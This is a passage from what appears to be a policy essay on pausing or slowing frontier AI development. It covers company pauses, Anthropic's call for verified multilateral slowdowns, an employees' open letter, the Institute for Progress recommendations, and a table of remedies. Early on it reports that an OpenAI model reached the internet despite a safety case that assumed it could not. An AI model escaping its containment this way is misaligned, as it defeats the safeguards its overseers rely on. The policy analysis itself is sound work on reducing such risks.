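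These pauses are good evidence that companies can show some restraint despite competition. Nobody forced OpenAI to pause in September, and it says that doing so had "a real competitive cost". But a pause of at most eleven days uses up only about an eighth of a three-month lead. A year-long pause for safety research would use up four such leads, so a company may not be able to stop for that long even if it can spend a week repairing its security.

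OpenAI also stopped only after something had gone wrong. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, and the company learned otherwise when it did. A company can correct an assumption like this and resume after a harmless failure, but it might not have that chance in the weekend scenario.

### Preparing to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that one company could stop alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front.

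Anthropic says a useful pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. The company compares such an agreement with the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and countries took decades to build the inspections and trust that such treaties need.

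Some critics don't believe that Anthropic's call for a slowdown is sincere. It came days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks that Anthropic's chief executive wants to keep going at full speed. Giansiracusa also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. By September Musk had publicly supported slowing down, though it is much easier to support a slowdown than to carry it out.

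Employees of the leading companies followed with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

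OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what AI systems can do. Later that month, President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead.

### The Institute for Progress recommendations

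The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, turned the general request in the employees' letter into 23 recommendations. It finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly towards automating AI research. It is less sure how much this will speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be, but thinks the risks are serious enough to prepare for.

IFP suggests an "if-then" approach, in which the government would first identify which kinds of automated research could do severe harm, and at what point. If a company passed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computers to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could do this without slowing down much. IFP's main concern is that large jumps in AI ability might one day come every week or even every day, and it says preventing this would still leave room for much faster progress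 than today's.

Politicians who disagree about whether such jumps are possible could still accept this kind of rule, because anyone who thinks a weekend takeoff is impossible should expect a rule that applies only during one never to restrict anyone. But the threshold has to be low enough for the rule to take effect before the takeoff is over, and IFP leaves the choice of thresholds to later analysis.

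Most of the recommendations prepare for that choice. IFP wants companies to publish more about how they automate research, and Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI. It also wants government and industry to develop ways to check what AI chips are used for, and to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. The United States and China could then use their talks to agree on guidelines and prepare to check each other's compliance.

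IFP also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and the machines that make them, to give the United States more time and leverage. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead lets the leading team take more precautions. But China may be less willing to accept inspections from a country that is trying to hold it back, so the controls could make an agreement harder to reach.

Stopping when tests show danger has long had support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI companies, cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They would probably have disagreed about how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

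### Matching remedies to failures

Which of these remedies would help depends on why the team is about to start the experiment.

| Remedy | The team doesn't pay for the harm | The team misjudges the risk | The team fears its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | Carelessness costs more, up to what the team can pay | Little effect until the team has had a near miss | Helps if all the rivals face the same law |
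| Compulsory insurance | Victims get paid, up to the policy's limit | An insurer gives a second opinion | Helps if all the rivals need it |
| A licence for the experiment | Can stop the team even if the gamble is profitable | Helps if the examiner sees the danger | Restrains rivals in the same country |
| Reporting | Little effect without a penalty | Outsiders may spot the mistake | Rivals can trust one another more |
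| A verified agreement to slow down | No effect if the team has no rivals | Leaves more time to find the mistake | Removes the reason to hurry |
| The team's own pause | Depends on its goodwill | Works only if the team notices the danger | Costs the team part of its lead |

The wrong remedy could leave the danger unchanged or even increase it. If every leading company agreed to slow down but spent as little as it could get away with on precautions for its experiments, the race would end, yet people outside the companies would still bear the risk. If instead only one country imposed enormous damages, its companies would become more careful while a less cautious foreign rival caught up.

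A licence is the most direct remedy for a lone team that risks other people's lives, because it works even if the team could not pay for the harm. Insurance and near-miss damages are more useful where regulators don't know which precautions to demand. Remedying a race between countries requires an agreement that each side can check, which is why so much of the summer's advice concerns verification.

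Anthropic and OpenAI probably need more than one of these remedies. Their leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did, which suggests the companies are in a race. But the companies also earn money from advances whose risks fall largely on other people, and OpenAI's failed safety case shows that a company can be wrong about its own safeguards.

The government could not reliably enforce any of the advance limits on a secret team with a small computer. Chip controls and inspections work because training today's most advanced models takes enormous data centres. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could be enough, the government wouldn't know whom to license or inspect. The team would still be liable for the damages Hanson proposes, but that would make it more careful only if it expected something to go wrong.
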